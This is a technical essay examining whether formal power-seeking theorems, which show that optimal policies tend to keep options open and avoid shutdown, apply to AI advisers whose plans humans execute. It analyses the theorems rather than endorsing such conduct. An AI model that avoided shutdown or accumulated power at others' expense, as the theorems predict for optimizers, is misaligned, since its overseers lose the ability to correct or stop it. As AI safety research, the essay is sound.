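# Whether formal power-seeking theorems extend to optimal plans recommended to humans

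## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which behaviour is best across a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the best known of them, that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* groups that paper with three others published between 2015 and 2023. All four try to make precise an older idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power.

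Turner and colleagues' model contains one agent, which chooses an action and then chooses again after the environment changes. Many AI systems instead write a plan at someone's request, such as a restructuring plan or a treatment schedule, which people may or may not carry out. Here, an *adviser* is a system that only outputs plans or recommendations, and the *executor* is the person or organisation that carries them out.

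It is unclear whether the theorems apply to advisers. They may, because the best plan for a goal is arguably the same whoever carries it out. If the best plan for most goals involves gathering resources and staying switched on, then an adviser that optimizes will recommend that. But the theorems may not apply, since an adviser that hands over a document gains nothing when the executor's options multiply. The answer depends on exactly what Turner and colleagues proved, and their results are narrower than the usual one-line summary.

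### States, goals and policies

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice. It has a finite set of *states*, each a complete description of the situation at one moment (in the video game Pac-Man, a state is whatever the screen shows), and a finite set of *actions*. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. A *reward function* r assigns a number to every state and represents the goal. Turner and colleagues vary the reward function and hold the rest of the environment fixed.

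A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. An adviser's output can be a written policy, which is a contingency plan ("if the supplier refuses, try the other one"), or it can be a fixed list of actions.

The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away a quarter. The value of following policy π from state s is then

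$$V_r^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step t. An *optimal* policy attains the highest possible value from every state, and $V_r^{*}(s,\gamma)$ denotes that highest value. As γ approaches 1, the next few steps lose their special weight and the average reward per step over the long run decides everything. Turner and colleagues treat this limit separately, and their result about shutdown belongs to it.

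A very small environment can show the effect. From the start, going left leads to outcome L, which can be read as shutdown. Going right leads to a room with a choice between outcomes R1 and R2. All three outcomes are *terminal states*, meaning whoever enters one stays there forever. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, present the same choice as a moment in Pac-Man, with a ghost on the left and a cherry and an apple to the right.

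Suppose only the final outcome matters and the three outcomes carry rewards of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the outcomes.

| Reward at L | Reward at R1 | Reward at R2 | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is optimal for four of the six goals, and going left for the other two. None of the goals rewards keeping options open for its own sake. Going right is optimal more often because two of the three outcomes that could carry the reward of 10 are on the right. The proportion is the same if the three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

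### POWER

The room on the right seems to put its occupant in a stronger position than L does. Turner and colleagues measure this advantage with a quantity that they write in capitals, POWER. They begin from a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and so they average, over many goals, how well an optimal actor could do from a state onward. For a distribution D over reward functions with bounded rewards,

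$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\left[V_r^{*}(s,\gamma)-r(s)\right].$$

Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the actor's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front turns a sum over infinitely many steps into something like an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

In the three-outcome example with independent uniform rewards, an actor at L has no choices left and receives r(L) forever, so the formula reduces to the expected value of r(L), which is 1/2. In the room, an optimal actor picks the better of R1 and R2, so the formula reduces to the expected maximum of two uniform draws, which is 2/3. The expected maximum of n such draws is n/(n + 1), so a room with nine doors would have a POWER of 0.9.

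One action *seeks more POWER* than another when the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER. This definition compares single steps. In a 2019 post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner imagines a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. The question of whether the clown sought power overall has no good answer, because stealing the money sought POWER but burning it gave POWER up.

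POWER also depends heavily on D. If D puts all its weight on the single goal of being at L, then L has the highest POWER of any state and the room has none. A theorem that held only for uniform rewards would therefore be easy to dismiss, and the early version of the theory in Turner's post assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed across states. The 2021 paper drops that assumption by defining "most" differently.

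### What "for most goals" means

Take a goal and shuffle its rewards among the states, keeping the numbers and changing only which state gets which. The set of all versions that one can produce in this way is the goal's *orbit*. The six rows of the table are the orbit of the rewards 10, 5 and 0, if one shuffles them among the outcomes alone. To say that option B beats option A *for most goals* is to say that for every goal r,

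$$\left|\{r'\in \mathrm{orbit}(r): B \text{ beats } A\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{r'\in \mathrm{orbit}(r): A \text{ beats } B\}\right|.$$

This means that in every orbit, at least as many versions of the goal favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues state the definition for distributions over reward functions, but a single known goal is just a distribution with all its weight on one reward function. The results therefore do not depend on uncertainty about the agent's goal.

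This definition is demanding because it applies to every orbit, so no special family of reward values can reverse the tendency. But it requires little within each orbit, since an even split is enough and ties are not counted. In the three-outcome example, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 can be assigned in three ways. Right is strictly better when L gets the 0, and left and right are equally good in the other two cases. The orbit therefore satisfies the definition, with one case favoring right and none favoring left. If all three outcomes have the same reward, left and right tie, and the orbit still satisfies the definition.

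The count weights every version of a goal equally. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good one.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 of the paper compares two actions available in the same state, called left and right here. Each policy that begins with an action gives that action one option, which is the discounted total of the time the actor goes on to spend in each state. The proposition requires an *environment symmetry*, a relabelling that swaps some states in pairs, leaves the others alone, and turns left's options into a subset of right's options.

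Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

- Going right seeks at least as much POWER as going left, for most distributions over goals, provided that the actor cannot get back to the starting state after going left.
- Going right is optimal at least as often as going left, for most goals, provided that the only way from the starting state to the states behind either action is to take one of the two actions there (or an action with identical effects).

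Both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If right also offers an option outside the copy, and that option is the unique best for some goal, then the reverse statements are false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the tendency runs in one direction only. The conditions about returning are included because an actor that could go left and then come back would lose no options by going left.

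Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy, and the three-outcome example does not satisfy them. Going left reaches L in one step, while going right passes through the room and reaches R1 or R2 in two, so no relabelling turns "L from the next step onward" into "the room for one step, then R1". Adding an antechamber between the start and L fixes this. Swapping the antechamber with the room and L with R1 then turns the single option on the left into one of the two options on the right. The paper does not work through this variant, but the variant meets every condition of the proposition, and R2 supplies the extra option that makes the tendency strict.

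Without the antechamber, the conclusion can fail. Set γ = 1/2 and assign the rewards 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 to the five states (the start, the room and the three outcomes). A direct count, which is not in the paper, shows that left is optimal in 70 of the 120 arrangements and right in 50. At this discount rate, the room's own reward has half the weight in the value of going right, so a low reward there can make left optimal even when an excellent outcome lies beyond the room. If the rewards are instead independent and uniformly distributed, a short calculation gives right a probability of 1/2 + γ/6 of being optimal. This rises from 1/2 for an actor that cares only about the next step to 2/3 for one that cares only about the long run. Turner's post gives the same two endpoints for a version with candy on one side and a choice between chocolate and a hug on the other.

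### Avoiding terminal states

When only the long-run average reward counts, one step in a room no longer matters, and symmetries become much easier to find. The average depends on the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these shares recurrent state distributions, but we will call them "long-run patterns". The simplest pattern is staying in a terminal state, and another is alternating forever between two states.

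Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns, A and B, that an actor can reach from the same state. Suppose that B contains a copy of A, again under a relabelling that swaps states in pairs, and that the patterns in A and B share no states with any pattern outside both sets that is uniquely best for some goal. Then, for most goals, an optimal pattern is at least as likely to lie in B as in A. If B also has a pattern outside the copy that is uniquely best for some goal, it is not true that, for most goals, an optimal pattern is at least as likely to lie in A as in B.

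The three-outcome example, which Proposition 6.9 did not cover, now fits without changes. Let A contain only L, and let B contain R1 and R2. Swapping L with R1 gives the copy of A within B, no patterns remain outside the two sets, and R2 is the surplus. When plans are judged by long-run average reward, right rather than left is optimal for most goals.

Corollary 6.14 is a special case that applies when there are at least two states in which the actor could stay forever. For any one of these states, ending up in some pattern other than staying there is at least as good for most goals. If there are at least three such states, the reverse claim, that staying there is at least as good for most goals, is false.

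The result about shutdown needs one more step, because the corollary covers only where an actor stays, not what it passes through. A robot might be able to idle for ever in the centre of a room. For most goals, staying there will not be optimal, but the robot may still cross that spot on its way somewhere else. An actor cannot leave a terminal state, so if most goals are best served by ending up elsewhere, they are best served by never entering it. Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and from this Turner and colleagues conclude that policies which maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into the ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns.

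The argument does not treat shutdown as special. The corollary also applies to R1, since for most goals it is optimal to end somewhere other than R1. L is optimal for fewer goals than the alternatives combined because it is one outcome against two. If going left led to three distinct terminal states and going right led to two, the same theorem would imply a tendency to go left. Turner's post explicitly assumes that a single state represents deactivation.

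How lopsided the count is depends on how many outcomes each option keeps available. In a Tic-Tac-Toe position that Turner analyses, one move keeps five final outcomes available and each of the others ends the game at once. If rewards are drawn uniformly and the actor cares about the distant future, the first move is optimal with probability 50%, and each of the others with probability 10%. The 2021 theorems do not guarantee such ratios for every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that the ratios can hold within each orbit, when they generalised the theorems to decision procedures that one can redirect by permuting their goals.

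### Why the count comes out this way

The proof pairs every goal that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set, and no two pairs share a goal.

Write A for the options behind left, B for the options behind right, and φ for the relabelling that carries A into B. Write $\max_A r$ for the value of the best option in A under goal r, and φr for the goal with its rewards relabelled in the same way. Suppose that left beats right under r, so that $\max_A r > \max_B r$. Then

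$$\max_B \varphi r\;\ge\;\max_{\varphi A}\varphi r\;=\;\max_A r\;>\;\max_B r\;\ge\;\max_{\varphi A} r\;=\;\max_A \varphi r.$$

The first step in the chain holds because B includes the copy φA, so the best option in B is at least as good as the best in the copy. The second holds because relabelling the options and the goal together changes no values. The third, the strict inequality, is the supposition. The fourth holds because B still includes the copy when the goal is r. The last holds because φ swaps states in pairs, so applying it twice restores the original labels, which makes the copy worth the same under r as A is under φr. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that right beats left under φr.

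Undoing a swap recovers the original goal, so two different goals never have the same partner. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many versions that favour right as versions that favour left.

In the three-outcome example, let φ swap L with R1. With rewards listed in the order L, R1, R2, φ turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5). This pairs each of the two versions that favour left with one that favours right. The other two versions that favour right, (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 10), remain unpaired. φ leaves the 10 at R2 in both, so applying it to them does not make left optimal.

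An optimal option has to beat every alternative, not only the one it is being compared with, so the swap must leave the remaining options unchanged. Theorem 6.13 ensures this by requiring that A and B share no states with the relevant outside patterns, and the condition on routes in Proposition 6.9 serves a similar purpose. Beyond that, the argument needs only a set of options, a value for each, and a choice of the option with the highest value.

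### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal policies do not always seek POWER, as Turner and colleagues show with an example in an appendix. From a starting state, an agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

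A small change to the three-outcome example reproduces these four numbers. Suppose the agent can stay at L forever or leave through a one-way door into the room on the right. All three outcomes are now available from L, so its POWER rises to 3/4, while the room's remains 2/3. But when R1 or R2 has the highest reward, going directly right is better because going through L only adds delay. Going left is optimal only when L has the highest reward, which happens one time in three.

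POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged across goals, while optimality measures how often an action is best. A state can therefore have high POWER without being on the best route for many goals. The two measures agree at a fork, where two actions lead to non-overlapping sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The same action then tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. The original example, with no door out of L, is a fork. Turner and colleagues think forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

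### The limits that the authors set

The theorems apply to exactly optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also state that the results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent systems will seek power.

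The paper notes that irregular randomness in the environment can make the symmetry for Theorem 6.13 hard to find. In the three-outcome example, a small amount is enough to break the symmetry. If the doors in the room are slightly unreliable, a person who picks R1 might land in R2 one time in a hundred, and the other way round, while L remains certain. No relabelling turns a certainty into a 99-to-1 mixture, so the theorem no longer applies. With rewards of 1, 0.995 and 0, left is now optimal in four of the six versions. These are the versions where L has the 1 or the 0.995, because when L has the 0.995, going right gives an expected reward of at most 0.99. For most other goals, almost nothing changes. With independent uniform rewards, right is still optimal with probability 0.663, down from 0.667. (Neither figure is in the paper.) The guarantee for every orbit is therefore much more fragile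 than the average tendency. Real situations have plenty of irregular randomness, so an argument about them can usually rely only on the average tendency.

POWER is calculated using the best possible policy, whether or not the actor could find it. For example, it assumes you could buy the winning lottery ticket, because some policy has you doing so. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the actor knows about. Under this variant, an actor can gain power just by learning how its environment works.

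The most important gap for safety concerns the effects on other people. The paper says there is not yet a formal understanding of "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. It conjectures that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but none of its theorems has that conclusion. In a review beneath *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth traced difficulties of this sort to the model itself. A state in an unstructured MDP has no parts, so it is hard even to express that several agents compete for the same resources or that an agent controls only one part of the world. This simplification matters fairly little when an agent is alone in its environment, but it is a problem from the outset when there is both an adviser and an executor.

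Turner has since become much more sceptical. In May 2023 he added a note to the post saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Reward adjusts a network during training, and the trained network need not pursue reward. This criticism applies less to a program that generates candidate plans and ranks them by an explicit score, since there the score does select the output, but it applies fully to a language model that developers trained with rewards and that now writes plans on request.

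### The assumptions that advice puts in question

For a single agent that chooses and acts, several of the theorems' assumptions are so natural that they are easy to miss. There are six that one cannot take for granted once the optimizer only writes a plan:

1. The optimizer acts. In an MDP the optimal policy is also the policy that determines what happens next, whereas an adviser's plan has to pass through other hands.
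2. There is one party whose power counts. POWER measures what can be achieved from a state by whoever chooses from there on, and after a recommendation that is normally the executor.
3. Every step goes as chosen. Executors may follow a plan in part, fall back on what they usually do, or refuse.
4. Reward depends on the states that the actions bring about. Developers may instead score an adviser on the text of its plan, or on whether readers approve of it.
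5. All versions of a goal count equally. People who ask for plans do not draw their goals at random from an orbit.
6. The choice falls on the option with the highest value. An adviser might instead write any plan that is good enough, or one that resembles the plans people usually write.

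## Plans carried out exactly as written

The case closest to Turner and colleagues' original theorems is one where an adviser maximizes a goal over outcomes in the world and someone follows its plan perfectly. The theorems apply unchanged if the plan covers every contingency, but they may not if it is a fixed list of actions.

### A written policy is still a policy

An adviser can write out a policy in full, as a table with one action for each state. The executor looks up the current state, takes the action beside it, and looks again once the environment has changed. If T denotes the transition probabilities, the chance of passing through the states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ is

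$$\Pr(s_1,\dots,s_n\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}T\big(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\pi(s_t)\big),$$

and it would be the same if the adviser took the actions itself. The rest of the theory rests on these probabilities. They fix the value of each policy, the options behind each first move, and the option that is best for a given goal. Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 compare sets of options, and neither contains a term for the party that acts. In the three-outcome example, an adviser whose goal puts 10 at R2, 5 at L and 0 at R1 writes "go right, then choose R2". The count is unchanged, with four of the six versions of that goal favouring right.

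*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, defines policies, plans and courses of action the same way, as a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. When the agent can see the whole state, it needs only the current state and the time step to choose well. In practice, the equivalence therefore holds only if the executor can tell which state they are in.

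*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) also states the result in terms of plans. Responding to the suggestion that people could just switch off a misbehaving system, Turner argues that the system will carry out a plan that scores highly under its objective, and that "the vast majority of objective functions" give higher scores to plans that avoid shutdown. Turner has in mind a system that executes its own plan, but the scores would be the same if someone else executed it. The 2021 theorems do not establish a "vast majority", however, since they guarantee no more than an even split.

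Assuming perfect execution also means assuming that the executor will use whatever means best serve the goal, which is normally in dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain means would help to achieve many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue those means. The second is harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law. Here, the adviser ranks plans by a single score and the executor carries out the top-ranked plan without scruples. If the goal itself gives weight to fairness and the law, the robbery may well rank below other plans, but that is only one of the many goals the theorems cover.

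### Fixed lists of actions

People often want a list of steps, which is weaker than a policy in general but works just as well if the environment is deterministic and the adviser knows where the executor starts. The adviser can then predict each state the executor will reach and write down the action the best policy prescribes there. Because there are finitely many states, the policy must eventually revisit one and repeat itself, so the list needs only a beginning and a loop, such as "then stay there". Unlike a policy, a list can prescribe turning left on the first visit to a junction and right on the second. But when rewards are attached to states, this never improves on the best policy, so the theorems apply to the best list just as they apply to the best policy.

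When outcomes depend on chance, the best fixed list of moves can start with a different move from the best plan that adapts to what happens. A worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, has two moves, each either up or down. Starting with down earns 20 whatever the second move is. Starting with up leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, a second move up earns 30 and a second move down earns nothing, and in the other these rewards are swapped. Both lists that start with up earn 15 on average, so the best lists start with down. A plan that starts with up and chooses the second move after seeing the state earns 30 every time.

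The form of the plan can thus change the best first move by changing what the first move is worth. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) makes the same point about a short route with two passages, where nobody knows beforehand which one is open. A planner restricted to lists of moves scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately. Letting the choice of passage depend on which one is open raises the value of entering.

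This matters for the theorems because the options that a list cannot use are often the ones that made the larger side larger. Suppose that in the three-outcome example a coin toss decides which of the two doors in the room leads to R1 and which to R2, and that anyone in the room can see the result. A contingency plan can still reach R1 or R2 with certainty. The best a list can do is "go right, then take the first door", which gives an even chance of each. With rewards of 10, 6 and 0, judged by the final outcome alone, the two kinds of plan compare as follows. (The example and its figures are not from the literature.)

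| Reward at L | Reward at R1 | Reward at R2 | Best contingency plan | Average reward of a list that goes right | Best list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | left | 3 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | left | 3 | left |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | right | 5 | left |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | right | 5 | left |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | right | 8 | right |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | right | 8 | right |

The contingency plan goes right in four versions, while the list goes left in four. If the middle reward is 4 instead of 6, the list also goes right in four versions, so there is no direction that lists favor for most goals. With independent uniform rewards, right is best with probability 2/3 for contingency plans and 1/2 for lists.

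The symmetry condition fails for lists because left offers a certain outcome and right offers only an even mixture of outcomes, and no relabelling turns one into the other. The condition holds for contingency plans even though the environment is random. The unreliable doors of the previous section were different because the random event came after the last choice, so no plan could respond to it.

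A list can still keep the tendency. If a third door is added that always leads to an outcome R3, swapping L with R3 gives the required copy, and going right is again best for most goals, though by a smaller margin than with a contingency plan. With rewards of 10, 9, 1 and 0, right is best in 14 of the 24 arrangements for a list and in 18 for a contingency plan.

Much written advice lies somewhere between a fixed list and a full policy. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2012) studies plans with at most k branch points. With k = 0 the plan is a fixed list, and with no limit on k it can be an optimal policy. Meuleau and Smith applied this to a Mars rover and kept k small partly so that scientists and mission staff could understand and modify the plan. The same reason applies to most written advice.

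A few branches can be enough to restore the tendency. In the coin-toss example, the single branch in "go right, look, and take the door that leads to R2" restores it completely. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a planner that works this way. Each candidate has a main plan and an alternative. The agent follows the main plan for the first one or two stretches, observes, and then continues or switches. In one test case, the agent should check a switch before walking to whichever door is open.

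Asking the adviser again after every step does not fully replace branches. If the adviser scores each list as though it were final, it will recommend "down" in the textbook example and "left" in the third and fourth rows of the table, and the better options will be gone by the time the executor asks again. To avoid this, the adviser has to account for the later consultation when it recommends the first step.

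### Procedures that a new goal can redirect

So far the adviser has always chosen the best plan available. Turner and Tadepalli drop that requirement. They consider any function f(X | θ), where X is a set of outcomes and θ is a setting, such as a goal, that directs the decision procedure. In most of their examples, f is the probability that the final outcome is in X.

Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. The function is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ reverses every preference for A, meaning that f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ) whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ). The pairing argument from the 2021 proof then works without an optimizer, so in every orbit at least as many settings of θ favour B as favour A.

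*Multiple retargetability* requires n such permutations for each orbit, under three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The permuted settings are all allowed. (If people could only ever have certain goals, a swap might produce a goal outside that range.)
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

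Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit

$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|\;\ge\;n\,\left|\{\theta' : f(A\mid\theta')>f(B\mid\theta')\}\right|.$$

The proof uses each of n permutations to make a copy of the group of settings that favour A. The settings in every copy favour B, and the third condition keeps the copies from overlapping.

The three-outcome example has n = 2, since L can be swapped with R2 as well as with R1. Swapping L with R2 turns the two goals that favour left into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10), which the earlier swap with R1 left unpaired.

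A phrase like "the vast majority" depends on the factor n, which guarantees that at least n/(n + 1) of the versions in each orbit favour B or are neutral. A share of 99% therefore requires n = 99. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli divide the screens a player can reach within 1,000 steps into those that require leaving the first room and those that don't. The first group is vastly larger, and n is the ratio between the two sizes, rounded down. This value of n assumes that a goal can attach any reward to any screen. If a goal consists only of a positive weight for each of four kinds of item, the proven factor drops to 3, because the first room offers a key and the other rooms add swords, torches and amulets. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which treats the question in abstract decision theory, concludes that results of this kind are more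 likely to predict behaviour where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that a procedure qualifies if its choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. One such procedure always picks the worst outcome, and in the three-outcome example it goes right unless L has the lowest reward. Another is an adviser that draws k options at random and recommends the best of them. For k = 2, a short calculation gives the probability of going right as 4/9 when L has the highest reward, 2/3 when L has the middle one and 8/9 when L has the lowest. Right is therefore again the likelier choice in four of the six versions.

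A procedure is not retargetable if it goes left regardless of the goal, or if it lacks the skill to do anything else. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the item-based goals, so changing the weights cannot redirect it. Likewise, an adviser that cannot work out how to get through the room on the right will recommend going left for every goal.

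The power-seeking tendency also depends on whether the procedure chooses between actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. Only the second requires staying on the road. Similarly, an adviser that picks a random outcome and writes a competent plan for reaching it will show the tendency, but one that strings together random steps need not.

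### Adviser and executor as one function

Theorem 3.6 suits advice because it concerns only the route from a setting to the probabilities of outcomes, and several parties can lie along that route. Turner and Tadepalli use this freedom for training. A reward function goes into a training process, which produces one of several possible policies, and each policy produces outcomes in the environment. An adviser can take the place of the training process:

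$$p(X\mid\theta)=\sum_{\pi}\Pr(\text{adviser writes }\pi\mid\theta)\;\Pr(\text{outcome in }X\mid\text{executor receives }\pi).$$

The last factor depends only on the plan and the environment if the plan is carried out perfectly. An unreliable executor's habits would also affect this factor, but p would still be the kind of function the theorem covers.

We still have to check whether p is retargetable over the whole chain from goal to outcome. An adviser that picks the best fixed list is as sensitive to its goal as any optimizer, but in the coin-toss example its recommendations favour left in four of the six versions. By Theorem 3.6, that would be impossible if the chain were retargetable from left to right.

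### Plans that are good enough

Real planners often settle for less than the best plan. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, AI planning researchers have commonly treated all plans that reach the goal as equally good, or accepted any plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. This is called *satisficing*, and one might hope that it weakens the tendency to keep options open.

Turner and Tadepalli model a satisficer as a procedure that picks uniformly at random among the options worth at least t, and they prove that it has the same tendency, with the same factor n. The table below shows the effect of the threshold for rewards of 10, 5 and 0. The middle row is their example, and the other two rows are additional calculations.

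| Threshold t | Rewards that are good enough | Versions where right is likelier | Versions with equal chances | Versions where left is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |

According to the caption of their table, two-thirds of versions strictly favour right for the satisficer, but the entries show one-third, with ties in the rest. The theorem still holds because no version favours left.

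The probability of going right, averaged over the six versions, is 2/3 in every row. A uniform choice among acceptable outcomes ignores their labels, so averaging over all the relabellings gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. Lowering the threshold changes which goals show the tendency but not its average size.

This conclusion depends heavily on the uniform choice, however. Classical planners often prefer shorter plans. In the three-outcome example, L is one step away and the other outcomes are two, so a planner that returns the shortest acceptable plan goes left whenever L is good enough. At a threshold of 3, that happens in four of the six versions. Turner and Tadepalli's result does not cover this planner, because the planner's choice depends on plan length as well as expected utility.

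A preference for familiar plans can have a similar effect. A *quantilizer* ranks the options and draws at random from the top fraction of some base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds when the base distribution is uniform. They conjecture that it also holds when every option in the larger set is at least as probable under that distribution as every option in the smaller one. Advice modelled on human plans may not meet this condition. Suppose that 90% of the plans people write go left, 5% lead to R1 and 5% lead to R2. A quantilizer that draws from the top half of this distribution goes left with probability at least 0.8 in all six versions. A built-in preference among acceptable plans can therefore protect against the tendency, although settling for less than the best plan does not do so by itself.

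### The adviser's own position

If people carry out an optimal plan exactly as written, any tendency the theorems establish for optimal policies in their environment also appears in the plan. Suppose a company asks for a restructuring plan. It can close at once, or it can keep trading and later choose between a sale and a merger. For most goals over these three outcomes, the best contingency plan keeps the company open.

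This plan avoids the company's shutdown, not the adviser's. The model's states don't include whether the adviser is still running, who consults it or what resources it controls, so the theorems cannot be used to rank plans by their effect on the adviser. Ranking plans that way would require a larger model, in which the adviser's condition is part of the state and affects which outcomes can still be reached.

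## Whose power a recommended plan increases

If the adviser in the three-outcome example recommends going right and the executor complies, the executor ends up in the room with the two doors and so has higher POWER. Nothing changes for the adviser unless someone asks it another question. Applied to advice, the theorems therefore imply that optimal plans tend to give the person or organisation advised more options.

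Such plans tend to avoid the executor's shutdown, which would mean liquidation for a company or cancellation for a research programme. A company's plan may well include replacing the adviser with a cheaper program next month. The company keeps trading either way, so the replacement need not reduce its options.

Turner and colleagues are concerned with designers who cannot deactivate their own agent. When an AI recommends a plan to a human, the corresponding concern is that the plan makes the human's project hard to stop, and those who might want to stop it are regulators, creditors or a board rather than the AI's designers.

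POWER overstates what many executors gain, because it assumes that they use their options perfectly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a person who picks the wrong item from a menu more often as the menu grows. Their measure of power peaks when the menu has about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ items, where β describes how reliably the person chooses and ζ how strongly the measure favours dependable results. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the peak is at about six items. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, every extra item increases POWER, so a plan that adds a fortieth item could raise an executor's POWER while reducing what the executor gets done.

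Some plans cannot be ranked by power. One plan might leave a company with cash but no patents, and another the reverse, and which plan leaves it better placed depends on what the company wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. When two plans cannot be ranked, the tendency to seek power does not help predict which one an adviser will recommend.

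### What happens to everyone else

In the models behind the theorems, other people are part of the environment, and a competitor's reaction is one more transition probability. This makes it impossible to read off who else gains or loses. Suppose that a neighbour would also like to use the room in the three-outcome example, and otherwise has to accept a single fixed outcome. If the room holds only one person, the executor's arrival lowers the neighbour's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. If the neighbour had no key and the executor leaves the door open, the neighbour's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The executor faces the same choice in both versions, so going right is best for the same four goals out of six. (The illustration is not from the literature.)

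Turner's thesis defends the conjecture that optimal policies gather resources at others' expense on the grounds that "there are only so many resources to go around". Thorstad objects that having more POWER only means being better placed to reach one's goals, and that an agent might use that position to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people can close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

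Gallow's point applies well to business, because a firm that ruins its suppliers has to find new ones. The point about benevolent goals is less reassuring for third parties. If a charity rents every warehouse in town to store food aid, other tenants have nowhere to put their stock, even though the charity's goal is excellent.

To go further, one needs a model in which several parties choose. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Stavrianos, working with Turner, defines POWER for a game in which each player has a private goal and all players act at once. With σ for everyone's strategies and $\theta_i$ for player i's goal, the definition amounts to

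$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(\theta_i,a_i,a_{-i})\mid\theta_i\big]\Big],$$

where the inner average runs over the other players' goals and actions, $a_{-i}$. It is the best that player i could do, on average over goals, if the others kept to their strategies.

Stavrianos proves that in *constant-sum* games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. This is because each player could get at least what they actually get, and the rewards they actually get add up to c. The total POWER equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Any surplus comes from mistakes that a player could exploit. In a chess game between two beginners, for instance, either could win by playing well, so both have the power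 to win.

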